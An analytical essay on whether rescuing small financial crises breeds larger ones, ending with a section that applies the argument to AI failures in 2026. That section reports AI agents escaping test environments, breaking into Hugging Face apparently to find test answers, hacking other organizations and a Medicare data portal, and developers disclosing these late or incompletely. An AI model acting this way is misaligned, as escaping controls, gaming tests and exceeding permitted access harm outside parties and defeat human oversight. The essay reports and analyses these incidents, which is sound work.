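Individual investors may remember for much longer. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) used American household surveys to test whether people who had lived through bad markets avoided shares. They averaged the stock returns each household had experienced, giving recent years more weight. After allowing for age, survey year and other characteristics, households at the 90th percentile of experienced returns held 5.7 percentage points more of their liquid assets in shares than those at the 10th (NBER, *Depression Babies and Risk-Taking*, 2009). The published version of *Depression Babies* also found that people with poor experiences were more pessimistic about future returns, which fits the first route from calm to risk, optimistic beliefs.

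In a simple version of the weighting, where the weights fall in a straight line back to zero at birth, a crash last year makes up 8% of a 25-year-old's lifetime average but only 4% of a 50-year-old's. Twenty years later the same crash still makes up 2.4% of the younger person's average. Malmendier and Nagel think the greater weight of recent returns in young people's averages explains why so few young households held shares in the early 1980s, after the poor returns of the 1970s, and why so many did in the late 1990s. But Cordes and Dierkes (2017), in *About depression babies and red diaper babies*, found a similar effect among Germans raised in the West and none among those raised in the communist East.

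Bouwman and Malmendier (2015), in *Does a Bank's History Affect Its Risk-Taking?*, studied American banks' regulatory filings from 1984 to 2010. Banks that had survived a period with too little capital later held more equity and took less risk, and the difference was still there 10 to 25 years afterwards. Banks that had only seen many others fail took more risk, much like the unexposed lenders in Amsterdam. Some of them may have concluded that they were better at banking than those that failed.

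The evidence on what lenders learn from watching others is mixed. *Organizational Memory and Bank Accounting Conservatism* (2021) finds that banks that had seen others fail recorded their own losses sooner and set aside more money against bad loans. A bank might do this and still make riskier loans, so both findings can be right.

All of this supports the weak claim, since people who have not seen losses take more risk. It shows less clearly that small crises protect against large ones. A bank that nearly failed and changed nothing was less likely to survive for Bouwman and Malmendier to study, so some of the caution they found may come from careless banks disappearing rather than from survivors learning from their near misses.

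### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund in Connecticut, founded by the bond trader John Meriwether. It mainly looked for pairs of similar bonds with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper one, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile. According to *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011), it had about $5 billion of equity and $100 billion of assets at the start of 1998, a leverage ratio of 20.

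When Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed into the safest bonds, and the gaps widened instead of closing. The fund lost 44% of its capital that month and ended it with leverage of 55, so a further loss of 2% on its assets would have wiped it out. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that if the fund failed, its lenders would all try to sell the same bonds at once. It brought together the big banks, and on 23 September fourteen of them agreed to put in about $3.6 billion of their own money. They took over nearly all of the fund, wound it up by early 2000 and recovered their investment. The fund's original owners lost most of their money but its lenders were repaid, so for the banking system this was a near miss.

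In April 1999 the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two main market regulators, reported on the lessons. It decided that the main problem was excessive leverage, and that hedge funds were not the only firms that had it. The four largest investment banks had average leverage of about 27 at the end of 1998. Yet the group proposed no limit on leverage. It relied mostly on better information and on lenders being more careful:

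| What the group recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| Hedge funds should publish more about their risks | Congress passed no such law. The Securities and Exchange Commission later made fund managers register, but a court struck the rule down in 2006 |
| Banks should manage their lending to highly leveraged clients better | Twelve large banks wrote voluntary guidelines in 1999 |
| Regulators should be able to demand risk information from securities firms' unregulated affiliates | Congress did not make this compulsory. The largest firms joined a voluntary programme in 2004, which closed in September 2008 |
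| Lenders should be able to settle certain contracts at once when a client goes bankrupt | Congress passed this in 2005 |

The last change made short-term lending against securities safer for the lender. Some legal scholars have since argued that it encouraged the kind of borrowing that collapsed in 2008. Meanwhile, Congress moved away from supervising derivatives, the contracts the fund had used for many of its positions. In October 1998, weeks after the rescue, it temporarily barred one market regulator from writing new rules for them, and in 2000 it exempted most of those traded between large firms.

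After the fund collapsed, the authorities had a good diagnosis of the problem nine years before the next crisis, and they did little with it. The rescue and the interest-rate cuts that followed may have made the problem look less urgent. But the banking lobby also opposed new rules and the economy was booming, and both would probably have been true even if the fund had failed in a more disorderly way.

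### Did the banks learn from 1998?

The crisis of 1998 frightened bankers as well as regulators. Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost about half its market value in two months. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz tested whether the banks that suffered most did better the next time, using data on 347 American banks and other lenders listed on the stock market in both 1998 and 2006.

Banks whose shares did worse in 1998 also did worse in the 2007–08 crisis. For each percentage point that a bank's shares lost in 1998, they lost an additional 0.66 points a year between July 2007 and December 2008. About 7.5% of the banks had failed by the end of 2009, and the chance of failure was 5 percentage points higher for a bank whose 1998 return had been 12.5 points lower, other things being equal. Returns in the autumn of 1997 did not predict the losses of 2007–08, and losses in 1998 did not predict returns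 in the quiet months of 2005 and 2006, so the pattern seems to be specific to crises. The link held only among the larger half of the banks.

This result is weaker evidence against learning than it looks, because it compares banks with one another. Suppose one bank had leverage of 20 in 1998 and cut it to 16, while the rest stayed at 12. It has learned something but will still do worse than the others in the next crisis. Some figures for the 51 banks that were in the worst third both times are consistent with this:

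| Share of liabilities | Worst third in both crises | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term borrowing, 1997 | 27% | 9% |
| Short-term borrowing, 2006 | 18% | 8.5% |
| Customer deposits, 1997 | 59% | 84% |
| Customer deposits, 2006 | 65% | 79% |

The weakest banks moved towards safer funding, though they were still twice as dependent on short-term borrowing as the others. The comparison is rough because fewer banks have figures for 1997. They were no more careful about growth. Their assets had grown 45% faster than other banks' before 1998 and grew 70% faster before 2007. The group also excludes, by definition, any bank that did badly in 1998 and learned enough to do well afterwards. Fahlenbrach and colleagues caution that banks may have bought assets they wrongly thought were safer.

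The banks whose shares rebounded most after 1998 did no worse than other banks in 2007–08, though they had somewhat higher leverage in 2006. If a quick recovery had taught banks that crises do not matter, these banks should have done worst. This is weak evidence against the idea that easing after 1998 kept banks from learning from the crisis.

By the same numbers, if regulators had closed the worst-performing third of the sample in 1998, about 116 banks, they would have removed 51 of the 116 worst performers of 2007–08. They would also have closed 65 banks that were not among the later worst performers. Closing 116 banks at random would have removed about 39 of the worst performers. A small crisis can remove the banks that would have caused the next one, but only to the extent that both crises expose the same weakness.

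### Collateral that nobody checks

*Collateral Crises*, by Gary Gorton and Guillermo Ordoñez (2014), contains the best-known model of how calm leaves lenders with less information. Firms have good projects but no cash, so they take out short-term loans and pledge land as collateral. Land stands for any asset that backs short-term loans, such as mortgage bonds. Some plots are good and some are worthless, and a lender can pay for an inspection to find out which.

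Take 100 firms that each need a loan of 100 and own one plot (the numbers are invented). Ninety plots are good. Each project has a three-in-four chance of success, and its average profit is 20% of the loan. If it fails, the lender keeps the collateral. An uninspected plot matters to the lender only if it is bad and the project also fails, so

gain from inspecting = chance the plot is bad × chance the project fails × size of the loan

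For an average plot this is 0.1 × 0.25 × 100 = 2.5. If an inspection costs 3, it isn't worth paying for, so lenders lend the full 100 against every average plot.

Suppose everybody initially knows the quality of every plot. Ninety firms can borrow and the ten with bad plots cannot, even though their projects are just as good. Each year, floods and new roads may change the quality of one plot in five. Lenders see that something has happened to a plot but not how it affected the quality, so they treat the plot as average. After five years only about three of the ten bad plots are still known to be bad, and after ten years about one is. More firms get loans and output grows, without anyone becoming more optimistic than the facts justify.

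Then news arrives that one in nine of the good plots has gone bad. If it comes at the start, when lenders know which plots were good, each of those still has an 89% chance of being good. The gain from inspecting is 2.8, so lending goes on as before. If it comes at the end of a long boom, lenders can't tell the plots apart, and each plot's chance of being good drops from 90% to 80%. The gain from inspecting rises to 5, so lenders will no longer lend 100 without inspecting.

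The borrowers then have two choices. They can take a smaller loan, small enough that the lender still has no reason to inspect, or they can accept an inspection and pay for it through the terms of the loan. What they do depends on the size of the shock:

| Chance that a plot is good after the shock | What happens | Total lending | Does anyone inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no shock) | Every firm borrows 100 | 10,000 | No |
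| 89% | Every firm borrows 100 | 10,000 | No |
| 85% | Every firm borrows 80 | 8,000 | No |
| 80% | 80 firms borrow 100 and 20 get nothing | 8,000 | Yes |

The shocks in the last two rows cut lending by the same amount, but lenders learn which plots are good only after the larger one. If the same news came again the next year, lenders would be back where they started, and lending would not fall. A small crisis can therefore protect against a later one if it is bad enough to make inspection worth the cost. In a milder crisis, firms lose credit and lenders still don't learn which plots are good.

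The model supports the middle claim in theory, because the same shock does more damage after a longer boom, but it does not support the strong claim in general. Once the boom is complete, the ten extra firms add 200 a year in profit. In the year of the inspections, total profit after inspection costs is 1,300, compared with 1,800 if the ten firms had never borrowed. A one-year slump would therefore cancel the extra profit from two and a half years of the completed boom. Gorton and Ordoñez conclude that a wise planner would inspect more than private lenders do, but would not always want to eliminate the fragility. The model leaves out forced sales and bankruptcies, which would increase the losses in a slump.

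Something like this switch happened in August 2007. Investors had been buying short-term debt backed by mortgages without looking closely at the mortgages, and on 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas froze three funds because it could no longer value what they held. A central bank that lends against doubtful assets at such a moment removes investors' reason to inspect them. Gorton and Ordoñez's later paper *Fighting Crises with Secrecy* argues that emergency lending works partly by removing that reason. The central bank keeps the borrowers' names secret, so depositors judge every bank by the average and stop withdrawing their money.

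Officials can also inspect banks themselves. In the spring of 2009 American regulators examined the nineteen largest bank holding companies, published an estimate of what each would lose in a deeper recession, and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion of extra capital. Investors learned which banks were weak without any of the nineteen having to fail. Officials can therefore replace the information lost in a rescue more easily than lenders' memory of past crises.

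### When a small crisis teaches

The most important feature that the cases in which people learned had in common was that those people had something of their own at risk. A rescue that comes before anyone is frightened would probably weaken the memory of the danger more than one that comes a little later. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured customers spent a weekend in March 2023 not knowing whether they could pay their staff, and may well have learned to spread their money across several banks. Customers of other banks only heard that everyone was repaid.

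Lenders also learn more from a crisis when its cause is clear. In Amsterdam they had taken too little security against one risky share, and the remedy was to ask for more. The failure of Long-Term Capital Management had several possible explanations: Russia's default, reckless hedge funds, or short-term borrowing by anyone who held the same assets as everybody else. Meriwether called it a ten-sigma event, a move of ten standard deviations. If prices followed the bell curve, such a move would almost certainly never happen in the lifetime of the universe, so the sensible conclusion was that prices do not follow it. But the term also let people dismiss the event as a freak that required no changes.

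Banks can also lose lessons when the people who learned them leave. *CEOs' Prior Professional Experiences and Bank Risk* follows 658 heads of American commercial banks from 1992 to 2022. Those who had previously worked at a distressed bank ran banks with more capital and cash, and recent bad experiences mattered more than old ones. But keeping the same people is not enough. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that 1998 losses predicted later losses just as well at the 43% of banks in their study that had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers throughout, told a reporter in March 2008, six months before the bank failed, "We learned a ton in '98". Meriwether started another fund in 1999 that borrowed less, but it lost 44% between September 2007 and February 2009 and closed.

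Even a lesson that people remember may not fit the next crisis. After 1998 banks paid closer attention to their loans to hedge funds, and when the hedge fund Amaranth lost about $6 billion on natural gas in 2006, the damage hardly spread. But by then the dangerous leverage was at the investment banks. Someone at Goldman Sachs had drawn a more general conclusion from 1998, that the bank should never again depend on short-term funding, and in 2004 got permission to borrow for longer. A senior executive at Credit Suisse said the bank came through 2008 relatively well because of its difficulties in 1998. Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, when customers withdrew their money after years of scandals and losses.

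## The costs of letting small crises run

A small crisis may teach lenders to be careful, but it also reduces output and employment. To test the strong claim, economists have to estimate, for the same set of crises, both the losses that support prevents and the later losses it causes, and almost none have done so.

### Central-bank support in 78 crises

*The Safety Net* (Ferguson, Kornejew and colleagues, 2023) uses the balance sheets of central banks in 17 rich economies, going back to Naples in 1587. A central bank's assets grow when it lends to banks or buys securities, and the paper defines a major expansion as a year in which they grew by at least 15%. Before 1870, nearly half of major expansions coincided with wars or revolutions and fewer than 15% with financial crises. Since 1945, more than 40% have coincided with financial crises. An early exception came in 1711, when the Bank of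 England bought government bills to restore confidence in them. *Five Centuries of Central Bank Balance Sheets* (Ferguson, Schmelzing and colleagues, 2022) reports that the discount on the bills fell from 3% to 0.75% within the month.

Estimates of what central bank support achieves use data going back to 1870. Central banks step in when a crisis is bad, so a simple comparison makes their support look harmful. Five years after a crisis began, output per person was 4 percentage points lower where the central bank had stepped in. Two well-known earlier studies, by Michael Bordo and co-authors and by Patrick Honohan and Daniela Klingebiel, also linked support to worse crises and probably had this problem.

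Ferguson and colleagues therefore looked for something that affected the central bank's response but not the severity of the crisis, and chose the opinions its governor had expressed beforehand. They classed governors who worried about moral hazard and inflation as hawks, and those more concerned with jobs and growth as doves. Each classification required at least three independent sources, with some evidence from the five years before the crisis. Richard Koch, who ran Germany's Reichsbank, was a hawk. Their slides from July 2023 quote him refusing, in January 1906, to let the bank become a cheap source of liquidity, and he kept to this in the crisis of 1907.

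Central banks gave large-scale support in 21 of the 43 crises that doves faced and in 9 of the 35 that hawks faced. After allowing for the country and the recent state of its economy, a hawk was 36 percentage points less likely than a dove to give support. If output ended up 2.5% lower under hawks (a figure chosen to match the result), and beliefs changed the chance of support by only 36 points, then support itself must have raised output by 2.5/0.36, or about 7%.

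That is roughly what they found. With central bank support, output per person was more than 7% higher within a few years, and the gains over three years added up to 21% of a year's output. Prices rose by about 20% over four years with support, but fell for three years without it. Investment also dropped by about 20% without support. Government spending did not explain the difference, since it was no higher where the central bank had given support.

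The method also magnifies any harm that hawks did to the economy in other ways, such as by defending a fixed exchange rate. It multiplies that harm by nearly three and counts it as an effect of the lack of support. The results remained similar when Ferguson and colleagues allowed for changes in interest rates and for the gold-standard years, which reduces this concern.

### The next boom, and a rough sum

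They then followed countries for up to twenty years after each crisis. They defined a credit boom as a rise in lending of more than 10 percentage points of GDP over three years, and a boom-bust episode as a boom followed by a financial crisis within three years. Countries spent 8.4% of years in boom-bust episodes after crises with support, compared with 4.3% after crises without it. After crises with support, the share peaked at 30% about fifteen years later.

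Simple comparisons misstate the effect if supported crises differed from unsupported ones to begin with. The estimates that try to adjust for this are larger, and the one based on governors' beliefs is an increase of 15.8 percentage points. These larger estimates support the middle claim.

Ferguson and colleagues conclude that central bankers face a trade-off, but they do not weigh the later losses against the earlier gains. For a rough comparison, suppose that the higher risk lasts twenty years and that each extra crisis accounts for three boom-bust years, the most that the definition allows. Suppose also that a crisis costs a third of a year's output, close to the median loss that Laeven and Valencia gave for rich countries in earlier editions of their database.

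| How they estimated the increase | Extra share of years in a boom-bust episode (points) | Extra crises in 20 years | Later loss (% of a year's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 4.1 | 0.27 | 9 |
| Allowing for economic conditions | 7.8 | 0.52 | 17 |
| Using governors' beliefs | 15.8 | 1.05 | 35 |

Support saves 21% of a year's output, which is more than the later loss in the first two rows but less than the loss in the last. The last row is the natural comparison because it uses the same method as the 21%, but it is very imprecise. Its 95% range runs from about 3 to 29 points, which would mean a later loss of between 6% and 64%.

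Several of the assumptions make support look worse than it probably was. The next crisis often arrives before the twenty years are up, and a loss fifteen years away matters less than one today. The 21% also covers only three years, and output was still about 7% higher at the end of them. But a short boom can end in a crisis too, and if each extra crisis accounts for fewer than three boom-bust years, there are more extra crises. On balance the corrections favour support, but the data are too imprecise to reject the strong claim.

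They also do not show why the later booms happened. Bankers may have expected another rescue, but support also keeps weak banks open and credit cheap.

### Eichengreen's criticisms

The economic historian Barry Eichengreen accepted both main findings and called them unsurprising, but he had doubts about the method. In *Comments on Ferguson et al., "Central Bank Balance Sheets"* (Eichengreen, 2023), he points out that the evidence on governors' beliefs includes biographies that historians wrote long afterwards. A biographer who knows that a governor refused to help the banks may describe him as a lifelong hawk.

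Ferguson and colleagues reply that if the labels given to governors partly reflect what the governors did, the benefits of support become harder to find, because support is more common in bad crises. This is a good answer for the short-run gains but a weaker one for the later booms. A biographer who knows that a crash came ten years after a rescue might be quicker to describe the rescuer as lax, which would exaggerate the later harm.

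Eichengreen also asks whether the governor really made the decision. In the 1920s Benjamin Strong, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, may have mattered more than the chairmen in Washington. Ferguson and colleagues use an index of central-bank independence that begins in 1970. For earlier crises they relied on historical sources and identified nine cases in which the central bank was not free to act.

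Eichengreen sees little purpose in four centuries of data when the estimates begin in 1870. He also doubts some of the labels. He would not count the Federal Reserve's balance sheet expansion in 1932 as a response to a banking crisis, because the bank runs of the previous autumn had largely died down and Congress was demanding help for farmers in an election year.

### Two halves of Mississippi

Another of Eichengreen's examples comes from Mississippi, where regional Federal Reserve Banks had a say in whether to lend to banks in a panic. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which covered the southern half of the state, believed in doing so, while the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which covered the northern half, did not.

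In November 1930 Caldwell and Company, a financial firm in Nashville, collapsed and set off bank runs across the South. Atlanta increased its lending to banks by about 40% within four weeks, while St. Louis's lending fell by almost 10%. Gary Richardson and William Troost compared the results in 2009:

| | Southern half (Atlanta) | Northern half (St. Louis) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks open, July 1930 | 135 | 165 |
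| Banks open, July 1931 | 121 | 132 |
| Fall | 10% | 20% |
| Wholesale firms, 1929 | 783 | 930 |
| Wholesale firms, 1933 | 641 | 607 |
| Fall | 18% | 35% |

If the northern half had lost banks at the southern rate, about 17 would have closed instead of 33. Both halves had the same state laws, so the laws cannot explain the difference. The northern half included most of the Delta, where falling cotton prices hurt farmers badly. However, the St. Louis Fed began lending more freely in the summer of 1931, and from then on the number of banks in the two halves moved roughly in parallel.

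The comparison is strong evidence that refusing to lend in a panic does harm that spreads beyond banks. It also qualifies the finding by Correia and colleagues that most banks that failed were already insolvent, since about half of the northern failures look avoidable. It cannot test the middle or strong claim, because federal deposit insurance began in 1934 on both sides of the line, so any later difference in how the two groups of bankers behaved would be hard to trace to 1930.

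### Lehman Brothers

On 15 September 2008 the American authorities let a much larger firm fail when Lehman Brothers, with more than $600 billion of assets, filed for bankruptcy. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund whose investors treated it like a bank account, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On 16 September it announced that its shares were worth less than the promised dollar. Within days, investors pulled roughly $300 billion out of similar funds, which had been buying the short-term debt that ordinary companies use to pay their bills. The Treasury guaranteed the funds on 19 September, and Congress approved $700 billion for the financial system two weeks later. Unemployment rose from about 6% to 10% over the following year.

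Lehman's failure caused only part of this. The recession had begun in December 2007, and house prices had been falling since 2006. The economist John Taylor pointed out that the worst strain in lending between banks came after officials announced a rescue plan with few details, several days after the bankruptcy. But the panic at the money-market funds followed directly from losses on Lehman's debt, and only a public guarantee stopped it.

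Critics of rescues reply that the mistake came earlier, in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank. Lehman and its creditors then had reason to expect similar help. They argue that if Bear Stearns had failed, Lehman would have raised more money or sold itself while it still could. But Lehman did raise $6 billion in June, so its managers were not just waiting for a rescue. Bear Stearns also had nearly $400 billion of assets, so its failure might have started the same panic six months sooner.

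A government that lets one firm fail may end up rescuing many others. Within a month of Lehman's bankruptcy, the authorities had supported AIG, the money-market funds and the largest banks. Any assessment of Lehman as a case of restraint should include the rescues that resulted.

### Raising interest rates against a boom

Central banks could instead try to prevent the crisis by raising interest rates during the boom, which economists call leaning against the wind. The Swedish economist Lars Svensson estimated the costs and benefits of this policy in a 2017 paper. He had argued against it while at Sweden's central bank, which raised its main rate from 0.25% to 2% between July 2010 and July 2011, partly because of concern about household debt. Inflation then fell close to zero, and by 2015 the main rate was negative.

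In Svensson's benchmark, keeping the interest rate one percentage point higher for a year raises unemployment by up to half a point, while a crisis raises it by five points. The higher rate reduces debt and so makes a crisis a little less likely. But it raises unemployment whether or not a crisis comes, and any crisis that does come starts from a weaker economy.

A simplified version squares the rise in unemployment, so that large rises count for much more than small ones. Let the chance of being in a crisis be 6% without the higher rate:

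average harm without the higher rate = 0.06 × 5² = 1.5

If the higher rate cuts that chance to 5.8%, unemployment is 5.5 points higher in a crisis and 0.5 points higher otherwise:

average harm with the higher rate = 0.058 × 5.5² + 0.942 × 0.5² = 2.0

The policy makes things worse. To break even, it would have to cut the chance of a crisis from 6% to about 4.2%, not just to the 5.8% assumed here. That 5.8% is illustrative, and the sketch covers a single period where Svensson's analysis covers many years, but he also found that the costs exceed the benefits by a wide margin.

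Critics answered that his result depends on how much interest rates affect the risk of a crisis. Tobias Adrian and Nellie Liang argued that higher rates restrain risk-taking as well as the amount of debt, so he may have underestimated the benefit. François Gourio, Anil Kashyap and Jae Sim showed that leaning can be worthwhile if a crisis lowers output permanently. Andrew Filardo and Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, at the Bank for International Settlements, modelled booms that build on themselves. In their model, a central bank gets more benefit from each rate rise if it leans steadily from the start than if it makes a single late move. These replies show that leaning could work under some assumptions, but not that it has worked in practice.

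In *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (2021), Moritz Schularick, Lucas ter Steege and Felix Ward studied financial cycles in advanced economies since the nineteenth century. They found that raising rates during a boom in credit and asset prices is more likely to set off a crisis than to prevent one. One likely reason is that asset prices fall at once when rates rise, but borrowers need years to reduce their debts, so leverage rises at first.

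The Federal Reserve raised rates in 1928 and 1929 to restrain share prices. In Japan, as Ferguson and colleagues recount, the central bank governor Yasushi Mieno tightened policy because he thought land prices were too high, and a long banking crisis followed. In both cases prices were already far above what borrowers could support, and the crash might have come anyway. The 2021 study concerns discretionary rate rises in the middle of a boom, so it leaves open whether a central bank could succeed by acting earlier. That would require recognizing a boom before it became obvious, which Greenspan thought a central bank could not do.

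### Crises and long-run growth

Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann found in *Systemic Crises and Growth* (2008) that countries with occasional financial crises grew faster on average between 1960 and 2000 than countries with stable credit. They identified the crisis-prone countries by negative skewness in credit growth, which occurs when lending grows steadily for years and then collapses. Thailand had a severe crisis in 1997 and India did not, yet Thailand's income per person grew more over the two decades around the crisis.

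An economy that grows by 3% a year for twenty years and then permanently shrinks by 10% ends up 63% larger than it began, while one that grows by 2% a year over the same period ends up 49% larger.

One explanation is that firms in countries with weak courts struggle to borrow because lenders cannot easily make them repay. If lenders expect a bailout in a general crisis, they lend more, and firms invest more. Growth is then faster on average, with occasional crises. The link between crises and growth was strongest in countries that had freed their financial markets but whose courts were only moderately good at enforcing contracts.

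Their finding that expected rescues contribute to growth as well as crises makes the strong claim harder to prove. But it is weak evidence about the United States or Germany, where firms can borrow without such help. It also doesn't show that a crisis is good for a country, because the growth comes from the lending, and a country that could get the lending without the crash would do better.

### Bagehot's rule

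Central banks can contain a panic without saving everybody. Under Bagehot's rule, they lend freely, but at a penalty rate and on good collateral, which protects the system and still makes borrowers pay for the help.

In 1866 the Bank of England refused to rescue Overend, Gurney and Company, a large London lender that had made bad investments. It then lent heavily to other firms and kept its lending rate at 10% for three months. Overend's shareholders lost their money and had to pay in more. London did not have another general panic until 1914, though Barings, a merchant bank, came close to causing one in 1890. The Bank organized a guarantee so that Barings's creditors got their money, while the partners lost much of their personal wealth.

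Eichengreen suggested that the later harm from support should depend on whether the central bank charged a penalty rate. Ferguson and colleagues tested this by grouping supported crises by how much the central bank's main rate had risen. A rise in the main rate is a poor measure of a penalty, because it affects every borrower in the country and may happen for other reasons, such as defending the currency.

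Modern central banks have mostly dropped the penalty rate. The Federal Reserve cut the extra charge on its emergency loans from one percentage point to half a point in August 2007, and to a quarter point in March 2008. Banks still avoided the loans for fear of looking weak. Olivier Armantier and co-authors found that banks would pay about 0.44 percentage points more to borrow elsewhere. A high rate can therefore defeat the purpose of lending freely.

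In March 2023 the Federal Reserve opened a new facility that let banks borrow against the face value of their bonds, so a bond with a market value of $80 could secure a loan of $100. The interest rate was barely above the market rate. The loans helped to stop the runs, but they broke Bagehot's conditions on both the interest rate and the collateral.

### Capital requirements

A regulator can also make owners put in more of their own money before anything goes wrong. This limits leverage whatever made it rise.

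In *Bank Capital Redux* (2021), Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Schularick and Alan Taylor studied bank capital in 17 countries since 1870. Countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a crisis, but their economies recovered faster afterwards.

Raising capital requirements at the wrong time can itself reduce lending. In 2011, in the middle of the euro crisis, European regulators told some large banks to raise their capital ratios. Reint Gropp and co-authors found that the banks did so mainly by lending less to firms and households, and hardly at all by finding new shareholders.

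Pressure to relax capital requirements usually comes when banks are doing well. In July 2023, four months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, American regulators proposed raising them by about 19% for the largest banks. The banks campaigned against the plan with television advertisements, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision proposed about 9% instead. By the end of 2025 the regulators had adopted neither version.

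### Making creditors pay

Regulators can sometimes impose losses on a failed bank's creditors without causing a panic, as European authorities did in June 2017 when they closed Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, and sold it to Santander for one euro. Its shareholders and junior bondholders lost their whole investment, but its depositors lost no money.

Imposing losses on a bank's creditors is dangerous when investors are already frightened. In late September 2008 American regulators seized Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, and left its bondholders with heavy losses. Within days lenders were withdrawing funding from Wachovia, a bigger bank. Denmark imposed losses on the senior creditors of a small bank, Amagerbanken, in February 2011. Other Danish banks then found it harder to borrow abroad, and the government soon made it easier for another bank to take over a failing one without losses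 to its creditors.

Italian officials shut two banks in the Veneto region the same month that Banco Popular closed, but they committed up to €17 billion of public money, partly to protect senior bondholders. Many Italian households owned bank bonds, which their own bank had often sold them as a safe investment. Imposing losses is easiest when the bondholders are professional investors who knew the terms, and when other banks aren't failing at the same time.

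### Stress tests

The 2009 US bank stress test, which estimated each large bank's losses in a deeper recession, worked partly because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that investors would not. Officials could therefore publish bad results without setting off a run.

In 2010 European officials tested 91 banks without such a promise behind them, and found that only seven needed more capital, a total of €3.5 billion. The large Irish banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, mostly because of its banks. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed a second round in July 2011 and had to be broken up that October. Investors have little reason to trust a test's results if officials are afraid to let banks fail it.

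American regulators have since narrowed their own stress tests. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion, a change that Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had lobbied for. Under the rules that followed, the bank would have taken its first official test in 2024, a year after it collapsed. Even an earlier test might have missed the problem, because the severe scenarios of those years assumed falling interest rates, and the bank failed because rates rose.

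## Smoothing over early AI failures

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, like the European officials who tested banks in 2010, examine their own systems, find faults, and have reasons to publish less than they know. In 2026 some of these faults became public because they had affected outsiders. AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks on a computer without a person directing each step, had broken into other organizations' computers during tests and training. The damage seems to have been small, but critics fear, much as critics of bank rescues do, that if companies and governments keep patching up small failures, a large one will follow.

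### Five ways to smooth over a failure

Smoothing over an AI failure means reducing the damage it does or making it less visible. The phrase covers acts with very different effects. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order medicines, and the agent sometimes orders ten times the amount needed.

| Act | In the hospital | Financial counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the failure | The developer finds the fault in testing and corrects it before the hospital buys the agent | Requiring banks to hold more equity |
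| Containing it | A pharmacist checks large orders, so no patient gets a wrong dose | Lending to solvent banks during a panic |
| Fixing the symptom | The developer blocks orders above a certain size and leaves the cause alone | Giving a bank new capital without asking why it lost the old |
| Keeping it quiet | The hospital corrects the orders and tells nobody | Keeping the names of banks that take emergency loans secret |
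| Shifting the cost | Patients or taxpayers pay for the harm | Bailing out a bank's owners and creditors |

Shifting the cost of a failure creates moral hazard because the developer no longer bears the loss. Fixing the symptom and keeping quiet both destroy information about the failure. Prevention and containment don't have to cause either problem, but they can if nobody keeps a record. A pharmacist who corrects the agent's orders by hand and never reports the errors leaves the developer believing that the agent works.

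### The argument by analogy

The argument against smoothing over has four premises:

1. Developers, users or governments smooth over early AI failures.
2. This makes people take more risk, or hides information from them.
3. Large failures therefore become likelier or worse.
4. The added loss from those failures exceeds the harm that smoothing over prevented.

Premise 2 includes the weak claim, premise 3 is the middle claim, and premise 4 is the strong claim. Premise 1 needs more attention here than it does for banks, because governments usually rescue banks in public.

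### Who disclosed the failures of 2026

Between 9 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing for their hacking ability got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and its investigators think the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI said on 21 July, five days after that disclosure, that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

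OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists two earlier warning signs. In May, agents used an internal software service to communicate with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July agents compromised the same service and caused an outage. The tests continued, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards to measure what the models could do, and it believes the safeguards on its public products would have caught the behaviour.

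On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has admitted to similar failures.

The slowest disclosure concerned Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. The dates come from emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

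| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's staff notice the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | About 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI apparently did not know for most of the first 54 days, so those days are evidence of poor monitoring, not secrecy. The next 29 are harder to excuse. OpenAI then wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. OpenAI later admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's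 *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Governments can also have reasons to control the timing of bad news. In the emails, Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases. If both counts are right, the public knew of at most a third. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem at every major AI company.

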